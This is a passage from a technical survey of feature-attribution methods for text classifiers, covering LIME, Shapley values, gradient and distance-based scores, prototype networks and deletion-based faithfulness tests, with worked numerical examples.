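LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), removes random groups of words from a text and estimates each word's effect by regression. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the standard implementation. For a text with $d$ distinct words, the program picks a number $s$ from 1 to $d$ uniformly at random, then removes every occurrence of $s$ randomly chosen words. It repeats this 5,000 times and records the classifier's probability for each altered text.

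The program then gives each altered text a weight,

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present, with heavier texts counting for more. Each word's coefficient is its score. A word that occurs twice gets only one score, even if it does different things in the two places.

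The expression in brackets is the cosine distance between the whole altered text and the whole original, each represented by a list of ones and zeros that marks which words are present. It uses neither token embeddings nor class vectors, so it doesn't make LIME a distance method in the sense of LDAV. The distance depends only on how many words are missing, so removing "superb" moves a text as far from the original as removing "the" does.

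LIME perturbs text only by removing words. Its tabular version, according to its documentation, draws new values for numerical columns from a normal distribution and rescales them to match the training data. Babiker and colleagues' criticism that LIME relies on a Gaussian distribution for sampling therefore applies to the tabular version, but not to the text classifiers in the LDAV paper. Their other criticism, that LIME ignores correlations between features, is fair, because LIME removes words without regard to which ones belong together.

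The time LIME takes is the number of altered texts multiplied by the time the classifier needs for each one. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

LIME's main weakness is the choice of bandwidth. At the default setting, a text with half its words missing still has a weight of 0.50, so the "local" model covers texts very different from the original. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the score for "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

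Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that the random variation between runs becomes small with enough samples, but at the default bandwidth their formula contains a factor of $e^{160}$, or about $10^{69}$, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. Their experiments with 5,000 samples still agreed well with the theory.

### Shapley values and how SHAP estimates them

A Shapley value averages a token's effect over every order in which one could add the tokens to an empty text. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) defines it this way, and grouping the orders by which tokens come before token $i$ gives the usual formula:

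$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ runs over all sets of tokens that don't include $i$, $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness, with the empty text as the baseline.

A text of 50 tokens has $2^{50}$ subsets, about a quadrillion, so programs have to sample. They can draw random orders of the tokens, add the tokens one at a time in each order, and average how much each token changes the classifier's output. A hundred orders of 50 tokens take about 5,000 runs of the classifier.

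Kernel SHAP instead uses regression, as LIME does. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that a linear model fitted with the right weights has the Shapley values as its coefficients, and that this needs fewer runs for similar accuracy. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the weight for a text that keeps the tokens in $S$ as

$$\frac{T-1}{\binom{T}{|S|}\,|S|\,(T-|S|)}.$$

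For a five-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.2 to a version that keeps one or four words, and 0.07 to one that keeps two or three. LIME's default weights are 0.91 for four words and 0.09 for one. Kernel SHAP thus gives a nearly empty text the same weight as a nearly complete one. Its formula divides by zero for the empty and complete texts, which means that the linear model has to match the classifier exactly on both.

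Shapley values, like occlusion scores, depend on how a token's absence is defined. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing absent features with reference values and averaging over the values that are likely given the features still present. For a gap before "good", averaging would mean filling in words such as "very" or "pretty" in proportion to how often they occur there. The two definitions agree only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not.

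### A classifier on which the methods agree

Suppose a classifier averages the static embeddings and applies a linear output layer:

$$f = w\cdot\bar x + b = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w\cdot x_i.$$

The gradient for every token is $w/T$, so gradient times input gives token $i$ a score of $w\cdot x_i/T$. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives the same score because the gradient is constant along the path. Occlusion also gives this score, because replacing a token's embedding with zeros removes exactly $w\cdot x_i/T$ from the sum. That amount doesn't depend on which other tokens are present, so the Shapley value is the same. LIME would recover the same scores if it treated each token separately, replaced embeddings with zeros, fitted the logit without a penalty on large coefficients and had enough samples.

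This agreement is specific to linear models. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP and occlusion correctly predict the effect of removing any set of features only if the model behaves linearly, and that the methods are then equivalent. They also found that the methods agreed on IMDB for a very shallow network, in which each word contributed almost independently of its context.

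The three-token example from the discussion of LDAV scores shows which methods produce scores that differ from the others, even for a linear classifier. The weight vector $w$ is $(2, 0)$, and the embeddings are $(1.5, 0.2)$ for "great", $(0.1, 0.1)$ for "the" and $(4, 0)$ for "superb".

| Method | great | the | superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero, occlusion with zeros, Shapley values with zeros | 1.00 | 0.07 | 2.67 |
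| Occlusion by deletion | −0.37 | −1.77 | 2.13 |
| Saliency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LDAV score, with $w$ as the class vector | 1.41 | −0.63 | −0.78 |

Deleting a token differs from replacing it with zeros because the average is then over fewer tokens. The score becomes

$$\frac{w\cdot x_i - w\cdot\bar x}{T-1},$$

which compares the token with the text's average. The ranking stays the same, but the scores now add up to zero, as LDAV's standardised scores do. "Great" gets a negative score because deleting it leaves a larger share of the average to "superb" and so raises the logit.

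Changing the baseline for integrated gradients has a similar effect. For an averaging classifier, using the same baseline embedding $x'$ for every token shifts all the scores by $-w\cdot x'/T$. This can change the sign of a token's score but not its rank.

Saliency gives every token the same score because a small change to any embedding has the same effect on an average. The LDAV score ranks "superb" last because Euclidean distance penalizes long embeddings.

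All of this applies to the logit. Softmax isn't linear, so even for this classifier the methods can give different scores when applied to the probability.

### "Not good"

The methods give different token scores when one word changes the effect of another. Suppose a classifier's score for the positive class is 0 for an empty text, +2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good".

Occlusion starts from the full phrase "not good" and removes one word at a time. Removing "not" raises the score from −1 to +2, so "not" gets −3. Removing "good" raises it from −1 to 0, so "good" gets −1. The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "not" comes first, it adds 0 and "good" then adds −1. If "good" comes first, it adds +2 and "not" then adds −3. The Shapley values are therefore −1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good".

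The gradients also depend on how the classifier responds to partly shrunken embeddings, so these four scores don't determine them. In the simplest case, the classifier's score is $2g - 3ng$, where $n$ and $g$ rise from 0 to 1 as the embeddings of "not" and "good" grow from zeros to full size. Gradient times input then gives the same token scores as occlusion, and integrated gradients gives the same token scores as the Shapley value. The LIME values in the table are for a version that weights each of the four texts by the formula above and fits the classifier's scores directly.

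| Method | not | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, gradient times input | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Shapley value, integrated gradients | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| LIME, bandwidth 0.25 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| LIME, bandwidth 1 | −1.7 | +0.3 | −1.4 |

Here, each pair of methods that agree includes one perturbation method and one gradient method. Occlusion and gradient times input both measure only changes from the complete phrase, whereas Shapley values and integrated gradients also include the steps between an empty text and the complete phrase. LIME's scores shift between those of the two pairs as its bandwidth changes, and its score for "good" changes sign in the process.

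The −1 for "good" correctly predicts the effect of deleting the word, even though it looks wrong. The +0.5 reflects that "good" is praise when it stands alone. It also makes the scores add up to the phrase's actual score of −1, whereas the occlusion scores add up to −4. Neither set of scores can show that "not" reverses "good", because each token is scored separately.

A score from static embeddings doesn't register the reversal at all, because "good" and "not" keep the same raw distances in every text.

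### Noise instead of removal

Removing words can produce inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by adding a limited amount of noise to a token's embedding. They use the method to explain a language model's next-word predictions, but it would work for class labels too. The method draws a vector of Gaussian noise and, for each token, searches for the largest multiple of that vector that leaves the prediction unchanged. The smallest of these multiples becomes the noise level for all tokens. A token's score is how much the prediction's probability falls when only that token receives the noise.

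With ten search steps and ten noise vectors, Noiser runs the model at least 20 times per token, compared with once for occlusion. Although it is a perturbation method, its scores are local in Ancona and colleagues' sense, like those of saliency. They measure how sensitive the output is to each position, which needn't match how much the word there contributed. In the averaging classifier, adding the same noise to any token changes the average by the same amount, so every token gets the same score, whether it is "superb" or "the". In a more complex network the scores differ between tokens, but they still measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

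In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) measure sensitivity with gradients. They choose a direction $u$ in the space of the model's final hidden vector $h$ and score each token by the length of the gradient of $u\cdot h$ with respect to the token's embedding. This length is proportional to the largest movement of $h$ along $u$ that a tiny change of fixed size in the embedding could cause. One backward pass computes the scores for all tokens.

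If $u$ is the output layer's weight vector for a particular word, the method is called Semantic Scope and is the same as saliency. Fisher Scope, which is newer, uses the direction in which the model's whole set of output probabilities changes fastest. This is useful in translation, where many next words may be acceptable. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $h$ and measures how much each token affects the model's confidence.

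For a classifier with two classes and a linear output layer, Fisher Scope ranks tokens the same way as saliency. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, so they always change fastest along the direction $w_1 - w_2$, and the score is the ordinary saliency of that difference times a constant. Fisher Scope can give a different ranking only with three or more classes. None of the three scopes shows whether a token raised or lowered the output, because their scores are lengths, which have no sign.

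### Scores from the data alone

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, neither perturb the input nor compute gradients. They argue that an explanation should rest only on unmodified data, a condition that LIME and the usual versions of SHAP don't meet. Their method, DFAX, takes a dataset along with the classifier's predictions for it. For each feature, it estimates how common the input's value is among examples that the classifier assigned to the predicted class, and subtracts how common it is among all the others:

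$$p_i(x_i \mid \text{predicted class}) - p_i(x_i \mid \text{other classes}).$$

Once the predictions are stored, explaining a text takes no further runs of the classifier.

Li and Ting tested the method on film reviews, among other data, representing each review as 300 numbers. If the features were instead the presence or absence of words, a word's score would be proportional to the difference between its frequencies in reviews labelled positive and negative. For example, a word that occurs in 6% of the reviews labelled positive and 1% of those labelled negative would have a score proportional to 0.05 in every positive review that contains it.

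DFAX closely resembles LDAV, although it uses no embeddings. Both give high scores to tokens that are typical of texts with the predicted label, and neither measures how the classifier uses those tokens. Two classifiers that label the whole dataset identically get identical DFAX scores whenever they make the same prediction, even if one relies on "superb" and the other on an actor's name that always occurs with it. Comparing their predictions on unmodified texts can't reveal this difference, however many texts are used. Removing the name can reveal it, but doing so creates an input that the data doesn't contain.

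## What the distance score assumes about the representation space

A distance score is informative about a classifier only if closeness to a class vector correlates with evidence for that class. This depends on how the classifier arranges its vectors and how its layers process them. LDAV compares static embeddings with trained class vectors, while post-hoc methods such as LogAt and PLEX use final-layer vectors, so the methods don't all rely on the same assumptions.

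### Later layers use the embeddings as the distance does

An LDAV score uses the embedding layer alone, so it can reflect the decision only if tokens close to the class vector are also the ones that later layers turn into evidence for the class.

The architecture doesn't ensure this. Euclidean distance weights every dimension equally, but a network's first layer can magnify some dimensions and ignore others. Suppose the class vector is (3, 3) and the first layer ignores the second dimension. "Moving", at (3, 0), is 3 away from the class vector, and "Tuesday", at (1, 3), is 2 away. "Tuesday" gets the higher score, although its value in the only dimension the network uses is a third of the value for "Moving".

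The evidence on real networks is indirect. In the DISK-CSV experiments, a plain average of the embeddings classified texts at least as well as the network above it, so those tasks may not require the later layers to do much more than average. Pretrained models change their vectors far more. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that a static embedding could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual representations, in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo. This doesn't rule out distance scores, since the vector for "superb" could vary a lot between reviews and still always indicate praise.

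A more direct check is possible. If the later layers use embeddings as the distance does, moving a token slightly towards the class vector $v$ should raise the logit $f$ of that class:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f\cdot(v - x_i) > 0.$$

One backward pass computes this number for every token. In the earlier three-token example, with the averaging classifier's weight vector as $v$, the number is negative only for "superb", which Euclidean distance wrongly ranked last. The LDAV paper doesn't include such a check.

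### Angles carry meaning

Cosine scores assume that two vectors pointing the same way have something relevant in common. In many models, all vectors point roughly the same way, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh found it in every contextual layer he examined. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) measured it in models that turn whole texts into vectors, entering each vocabulary item as a separate text. The average cosine between two items was 0.79 for one model and 0.51 for another, compared with about 0 for evenly spread vectors. A cosine of 0.8 with a class vector may therefore be no higher than the cosine between two unrelated words.

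Anisotropy alone doesn't necessarily change a ranking. If every token has the same large value in one dimension, that value adds the same amount to every dot product and squared Euclidean distance. The ranking changes when the large values differ between tokens.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few dimensions often dominate the cosine between representations. They split the cosine into one term per dimension and found that one of BERT's 768 dimensions contributed 88% of the average cosine between random tokens in layer 11. They then removed the dominant dimension from each layer and measured how much of the original variation in cosine the other 767 could explain.

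| Model | Static embeddings | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.999 | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| GPT-2 | 0.999 | 0.967 | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa | 0.810 | 0.591 | 0.566 |
| XLNet | 0.999 | 0.124 | 0.028 |

In BERT's layer 11, one dimension almost entirely determines which pairs of tokens count as similar. GPT-2 appears to depend less on any single dimension, but removing three dimensions instead of one lowers its figure for layer 12 to 0.232. Results for Euclidean distance were similar.

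Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and recorded how the models' word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine mostly weren't the ones that mattered to the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. These dimensions were strongly related to a token's position and to punctuation, so a distance score in a late layer could highlight full stops. PLEX's raw distances and SIDU's cosines do nothing to reduce their influence. LogAt can reduce it somewhat, because the classification head can give such a dimension a small weight.

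Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated over many tokens. LDAV's standardisation doesn't do this, because it rescales the distances within one text after computing them.

The static embeddings of these four models were largely free of the problem, which favours LDAV, but newer models may differ. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent large language models and found that GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

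*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) offers a simple test based on the share of a model's total variance that lies in its most variable dimension. In GPT-2 the share was 41%. In the nine models where it exceeded 1%, comparing the rank order of the numbers in two vectors matched the similarity labels of sentence pairs better than cosine did, by 0.053 in rank correlation. Removing the ten dominant directions raised cosine's correlation in these models from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely reduced the other measures' advantage over cosine, so the dominant directions were probably the cause. In the ten other models, removing the dominant directions made cosine slightly worse, so it is unwise to remove them without measuring the share first. All these results are for pairs of sentences, and nobody in this literature seems to have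 repeated them for tokens and class vectors.

Well-spread vectors can still have arbitrary angles. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommender models, which use dot products to predict what users will like. In some of these models, doubling a dimension in one set of vectors and halving it in the other changes the cosines but not the predictions. The same can happen between a classifier's output layer and the vectors it multiplies, if the preceding layer can absorb the change of scale. In an invented example, the class vector is (1, 1), "moving" is (3, 0) and "clever" is (1, 1). Halving the first dimension of the token vectors and doubling that of the class vector leaves the dot products at 3 for "moving" and 2 for "clever", but "moving" replaces "clever" as the token with the higher cosine to the class vector.

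| Measure | moving | clever | moving, rescaled | clever, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.24 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.50 |

The classifier is the same in both versions, but the word ranked first differs between them, whether the score uses cosine or Euclidean distance. Penalising large weights during training can single out one version, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether its cosines are the most meaningful. They recommend training for cosine if one intends to use it. SFFA does this, while LDAV trains with cosine but computes its scores with Euclidean distance.

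Even stable angles may reflect the wrong kind of similarity. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) lists the nearest neighbours of "ashamed" in a BERT classifier fine-tuned on IMDB. In the embedding layer, "proud" is closer to "ashamed" than "shame" is. "Proud" and "ashamed" occur in similar sentences, so pretraining placed them together, and fine-tuning for sentiment didn't separate them. Distances between a class vector and these static embeddings would not reliably distinguish praise from criticism.

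### Length carries meaning

Euclidean distance and the dot product also depend on the length of a token's vector, which varies with how common the word is. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found that BERT's static embeddings had an average length of 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.45 for words ranked beyond 5,000th.

This difference matters for Euclidean distance because the squared distance from a word vector to the class vector includes the word vector's squared length. That term is 0.90 for the more common word and 2.10 for the rarer one. To be equally close to the class vector, the rarer word needs a dot product with it that is 0.6 higher. That is a large difference if the class vector has length one, because a word's dot product with it then can't exceed the length of the word's own vector.

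According to *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022), the squared length of a word's vector reflects how much the word changes the probabilities of the words around it. The relationship also held approximately for contextual vectors in RoBERTa and Llama 2 when length was measured from a reference vector. But because NormXLogit multiplies by length, it also raises the scores of words that are informative about their neighbours and irrelevant to the label.

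Rare words pose another problem for classifiers that start from random embeddings. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the embeddings of most rarer words remain correlated with their random starting values, even after a language model's long training. LDAV's training sets are much smaller. The AG News set has 102,080 stories of at most 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 59,706, so an entry occurs about 34 times on average, and most entries must occur far less often. The distance between a rare word and its class vector may therefore depend partly on the word's random starting values, and retraining the classifier could change the word's score considerably.

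### A token's contextual vector still belongs to the token

Methods that score final-layer vectors assume that the vector at the position of "lacks" still represents "lacks". Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested this assumption on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset. They took each token's contextual vector from BERT and tried to recover the original token by finding the nearest input embedding in the same example. Recovery worked well up to about layer 4 and then got steadily worse. After training a linear map from the contextual vectors to the input embeddings, they could recover 93% of tokens even in the last layer.

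So the representation still encodes the token's identity, but plain distance to the embeddings no longer reveals it. The encoding also changes from layer to layer. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12.

A token can be recoverable from its contextual vector even when most of that vector comes from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each contextual vector. A token's median contribution to its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The examples averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is about six times an equal share. But in the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the token itself in 30% of cases.

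Fine-tuning for classification may further weaken the link between a token's vector and its original embedding. In Conti and colleagues' IMDB classifier, the vector for "ashamed" stayed closest to the embedding of "ashamed" through layer 9. In layer 10, it was closest to the end-of-text marker. By the last layer, its nearest neighbours included "2005", "courses" and "productive", and most of the other tokens in the review were closest to "scenery". This is a single review, and Conti and colleagues didn't use a learned map, which might have recovered the words. Still, the result suggests that the last layer's vectors have little to do with the embedding space. This is unsurprising, because nothing in this classifier's training encouraged the final vectors of ordinary tokens to stay readable.

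If the assumption fails, the highlighting can reflect the right evidence but mark the wrong word, as in the earlier one-layer example, where "film" was highlighted for evidence that came from "great". LDAV avoids this problem by using static embeddings, but these ignore context.

### Texts of one class line up along one direction

A single vector can represent a class only if the texts in that class point in roughly the same direction. Babiker and colleagues checked this by reducing each text's average embedding to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The AG News and IMDB texts showed no clear clusters without LDAV training, but after it, texts with the same predicted label lay roughly along a line.

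The plots confirm that training with $L_2$ turned the average embedding towards the class vector, as intended, but they don't show that individual word embeddings are equally well aligned. Suppose each token in a 50-token review has a component of 0.3 along the class vector and a component of length 1 in a random direction at right angles to it. Each token's cosine with the class vector is only 0.29. In the average, the random components mostly cancel, shrinking to a length of about $1/\sqrt{50} = 0.14$, and the cosine rises to 0.90. Text embeddings can therefore lie close to a line even when most of their word embeddings are far from it.

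Post-hoc methods need ordinary training to produce the alignment by itself. Research on *neural collapse* suggests that it sometimes does. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues long after a network fits its training data, the vectors entering the output layer converge towards the mean of their class. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and separated by equal angles, so the cosine between any two of them is −1 with two classes and −1/3 with four. Each class's output weights end up pointing in the same direction as its mean. The network then in effect picks the class with the nearest mean, and the output weights would be ideal class vectors for whole texts.

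Text classifiers may not reach collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists equally large classes and noise-free labels among the conditions for collapse, and real text datasets often lack one or both. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for collapse in BERT classifiers trained on MultiNLI and on online comments labelled toxic or not. They measured the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them. The ratio dropped early and then stayed roughly constant, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps.

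Hill and colleagues probably measured more than the vector that the output layer uses. They give the size of a MultiNLI text's representation as 98,304 numbers, which is exactly 128 tokens times BERT's 768 dimensions. If they did include the vectors of all the tokens, differences in wording would keep the ratio high even if the CLS vector had collapsed. That measurement is more relevant to distance scores, which use the tokens' vectors too. Even a full collapse would help only a little, because they note that earlier research found it only on training data, and users want explanations of new texts.

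### One vector per class is enough

The sports stories in AG News cover many sports. If the cricket words lie around (1, 0) and the baseball words around (0, 1), a class vector that averages them is (0.5, 0.5). Typical words of either sport have a cosine of 0.71 with it. A generic word such as "season", which occurs equally with both, might lie at (0.5, 0.5) and get a cosine of 1, so it would score as better evidence for the sports class than typical cricket or baseball words.

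Prototype networks avoid this by learning several reference vectors, or prototypes, per class. In *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023), the classifier computes the similarity between a text's vector and every prototype, and a linear layer turns these similarities into logits. Training pulls a text towards prototypes of its own class and pushes it away from the nearest prototypes of other classes. With RoBERTa-large, accuracy generally rose with the number of prototypes up to about 1,000 in total, then levelled off on some tasks.

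A class doesn't necessarily need hundreds of vectors. A RoBERTa-large classifier with one weight vector per class reached 95.6% on IMDB, against 95.8% for proto-lm. One vector per class is evidently enough after 24 layers of processing, because the network can map cricket and baseball stories to the same region. Static embeddings have had no such processing, so the assumption is riskier for LDAV than for methods that use the output weights.

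Proto-lm's prototypes represent whole texts. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, instead match each prototype to a short span of the text. In one positive review, their model, ProtoLens, matched three spans to prototypes. ProtoLens reached 90.3% on IMDB, compared with 87.1% for the best earlier prototype model they tested.

| Span | Similarity | Weight | Product |
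|---|---|---|---|
| "some great actors playing these characters" | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.680 |
| "highly entertaining flick" | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.697 |
| "crime comedy that's often very funny" | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.136 |

The prediction depends on similarity times weight, so the closest match isn't the most influential one. Here the top two are nearly tied, but the error could be large if the weights varied more.

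Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, found this mistake in published prototype language models, including proto-lm, which three of them had developed. The models presented the prototypes closest to the input text as the most influential, ignoring the weights in the final layer. A second flaw is that the models showed users the nearest training text in place of each prototype, because a prototype is only a list of numbers. That text played no part in the computation, and in the two models the researchers measured, every prototype was some distance from its text.

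The proposed fix, Faithful Alignment, ranks prototypes by similarity times weight and replaces each prototype with the vector of a training text. It also requires the weights to be positive, so that no prototype can count against a class. On average, accuracy rose by 0.7 points for proto-lm and 0.6 for ProtoPatient, and fell by 2.9 for ProtoTex. Accuracy fell much further in some cases. On a small two-class inference dataset, ProtoTex with BERT dropped from 66.7% to 53.0%, which is close to guessing.

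The positive weights don't achieve their purpose either. Suppose a prototype has a weight of −2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Adding 3 to both makes them 1 and 3. Both logits rise by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, and the prototype still favours "negative". But if the model predicts "positive", the explanation now lists this prototype as support. Using the difference between two classes' weights fixes this, as it does for LogAt.

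### What training can enforce

LDAV's loss aligns the texts of a class with each other and with a vector for that class. The two terms it adds to cross-entropy, $L_2$ and $L_3$, both appear to be necessary. In an ablation, Babiker and colleagues had to delete 23% of a text's words to change the label with the full loss, 63% without $L_2$ and 66% without $L_3$. The result without $L_3$ makes sense geometrically, because $L_2$ on its own is smallest when all embeddings and all class vectors point the same way. Without $L_3$ to keep the class vectors apart, only cross-entropy works against this.

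Training can also remove differences in vector length. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) learns class prototypes on a hypersphere, where every vector has the same length, so the choice of measure no longer affects the ranking. Angles are harder to control. E5-Mistral, one of the models in Parupudi's comparison, was trained for cosine similarity but still had an excessive share of its variance in one dimension.

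LDAV's loss has no term that makes the later layers use the embeddings the same way the distance does. The only sure way to get this is to base the decision on the distance itself, as DISK-CSV's small classifier and the prototype networks do, and to include in the score everything else the decision depends on.

A post-hoc method has to work with the representation space the model has already learned. It can measure anisotropy and reduce its effects by standardising the dimensions, and it can use gradients to check whether moving towards the class vector raises the logit. It can't make a final-layer vector represent only its own token. Isolating each token's contribution would require following it through the layers, as DecompX does, and the result would no longer be a distance score.

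## How faithfulness is tested, and how the tests mislead

Without a known correct explanation to compare against, researchers usually rely on deletion tests. If the highest-scored tokens mattered most, removing them should change the prediction more than removing other tokens would.

### Six deletion measures

Suppose a classifier labels "entirely predictable and lacks energy" negative with a probability of 0.95, and an attribution method ranks the tokens in the order "predictable", "lacks", "energy", "entirely", "and". Removing them one after another in that order gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40. Keeping only "predictable" and "lacks" gives 0.90.

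In the table, $p(x)$ is the probability of the originally predicted class for the full text, $x_{-u}$ is the text without its $u$ highest-scored tokens, and $x_u$ is those tokens alone. The example values use $u = 2$, except for the switching point and AOPC.

| Measure | Definition | Example | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation score | Share of texts that keep their label for $x_{-u}$ | 0 (the label changes) | Lower |
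| Log-odds change | Average of $\log\,[p(x_{-u})/p(x)]$ | −0.75 | Lower |
| Switching point | Share of tokens removed before the label changes | 2/5 = 0.4 | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness | $p(x) - p(x_{-u})$ | 0.50 | Higher |
| Sufficiency | $p(x) - p(x_u)$ | 0.05 | Lower |
| AOPC | Average of $p(x) - p(x_{-u})$ over several values of $u$ | 0.46 | Higher |

Babiker and colleagues report all of these for LDAV except sufficiency. Some papers use other names or signs. For example, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

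"Log-odds change" is a misleading name, because the formula compares probabilities, not odds. The true change in log odds in the example is about −3.1. The logarithm also gives great weight to tiny probabilities. A fall from 0.45 to 0.00001 counts as −10.7, though the probability moves less than in the example. A few such texts can therefore dominate the average.

The degradation score and the switching point have the opposite problem. They measure only changes that flip the label, so they miss the fall from 0.95 to 0.80 when "predictable" is removed.

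AOPC depends on which amounts of deletion are included in the average. In the example, averaging over one and two removed tokens gives 0.33 instead of 0.46. Babiker and colleagues averaged over five amounts between 10% and 23% of the words for IMDB and the consumer complaints, and between 15% and 40% for AG News and DBpedia, because the classifiers for those two datasets seemed to use more of the text. Their AOPC values for the two pairs of datasets are therefore not on the same scale.

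All six measures depend only on the ranking, so they can't show whether a token with a score of 0.9 should have had 0.6. The sensitivity-n test does check the sizes, by requiring the scores of any $n$ tokens to add up to the change in output when those tokens are removed. But Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normalized AOPC* that meeting this requirement can be impossible. If either of two words is enough for an output of 1, removing one changes nothing, so each should score 0. Removing both, however, changes the output by 1, so their scores should add up to 1.

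### Removing words makes texts unfamiliar

A classifier trained on whole reviews has seen few texts like "entirely and energy". *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a BERT classifier trained on the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment data, so the output depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. If one training run gives the mask token a positive probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, "superb", at 0.95 in both, gets a comprehensiveness of 0.05 in the first and 0.75 in the second, although both runs learned the same thing about "superb".

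The usual form of this objection is that one can't tell whether the prediction changed because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase and colleagues reject it because, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, while behaviour on unfamiliar inputs also depends on the random seed. The fall is therefore real, but it may be weak evidence of how the classifier handles ordinary reviews.

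The way words are removed also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from SNLI and SST-2 texts in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. On SST-2, setting embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than mask tokens did, and deleting the tokens lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention. Filling the gaps with words suggested by a language model was often more than ten points worse than the best option, though part of this may be because plausible but wrong words lead the classifier to the wrong label. Babiker and colleagues used the padding token, which was not among the five. Padding normally appears only at the edge of a text, so a text with padding in the middle of a sentence is probably also unlike the network's usual input.

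Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a second copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also lowered many deletion scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations fell from 0.52 to 0.36. They take this as evidence that strange inputs had inflated the scores. That is plausible, but training on texts with gaps may also have taught the classifier to use more of the words, in which case each word really does matter less.

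### Retraining, and classifiers that accept masks

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test from image classification, to text. The test masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in every text, trains a new classifier on the masked texts and measures its accuracy, then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. If accuracy falls faster than it does when random tokens are masked, the scores picked out something important. Each new classifier is trained on masked texts, so they are no longer unlike its training data.

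Redundant words can make a good method fail this test. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", and a retrained classifier can learn the sentiment from that. Madsen and colleagues therefore propose Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the scores with the retrained classifier after each round, so that "liked" ranks highest once "great" is masked. On an artificial problem with 16 features, four of them informative and interchangeable, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, while plain ROAR did not.

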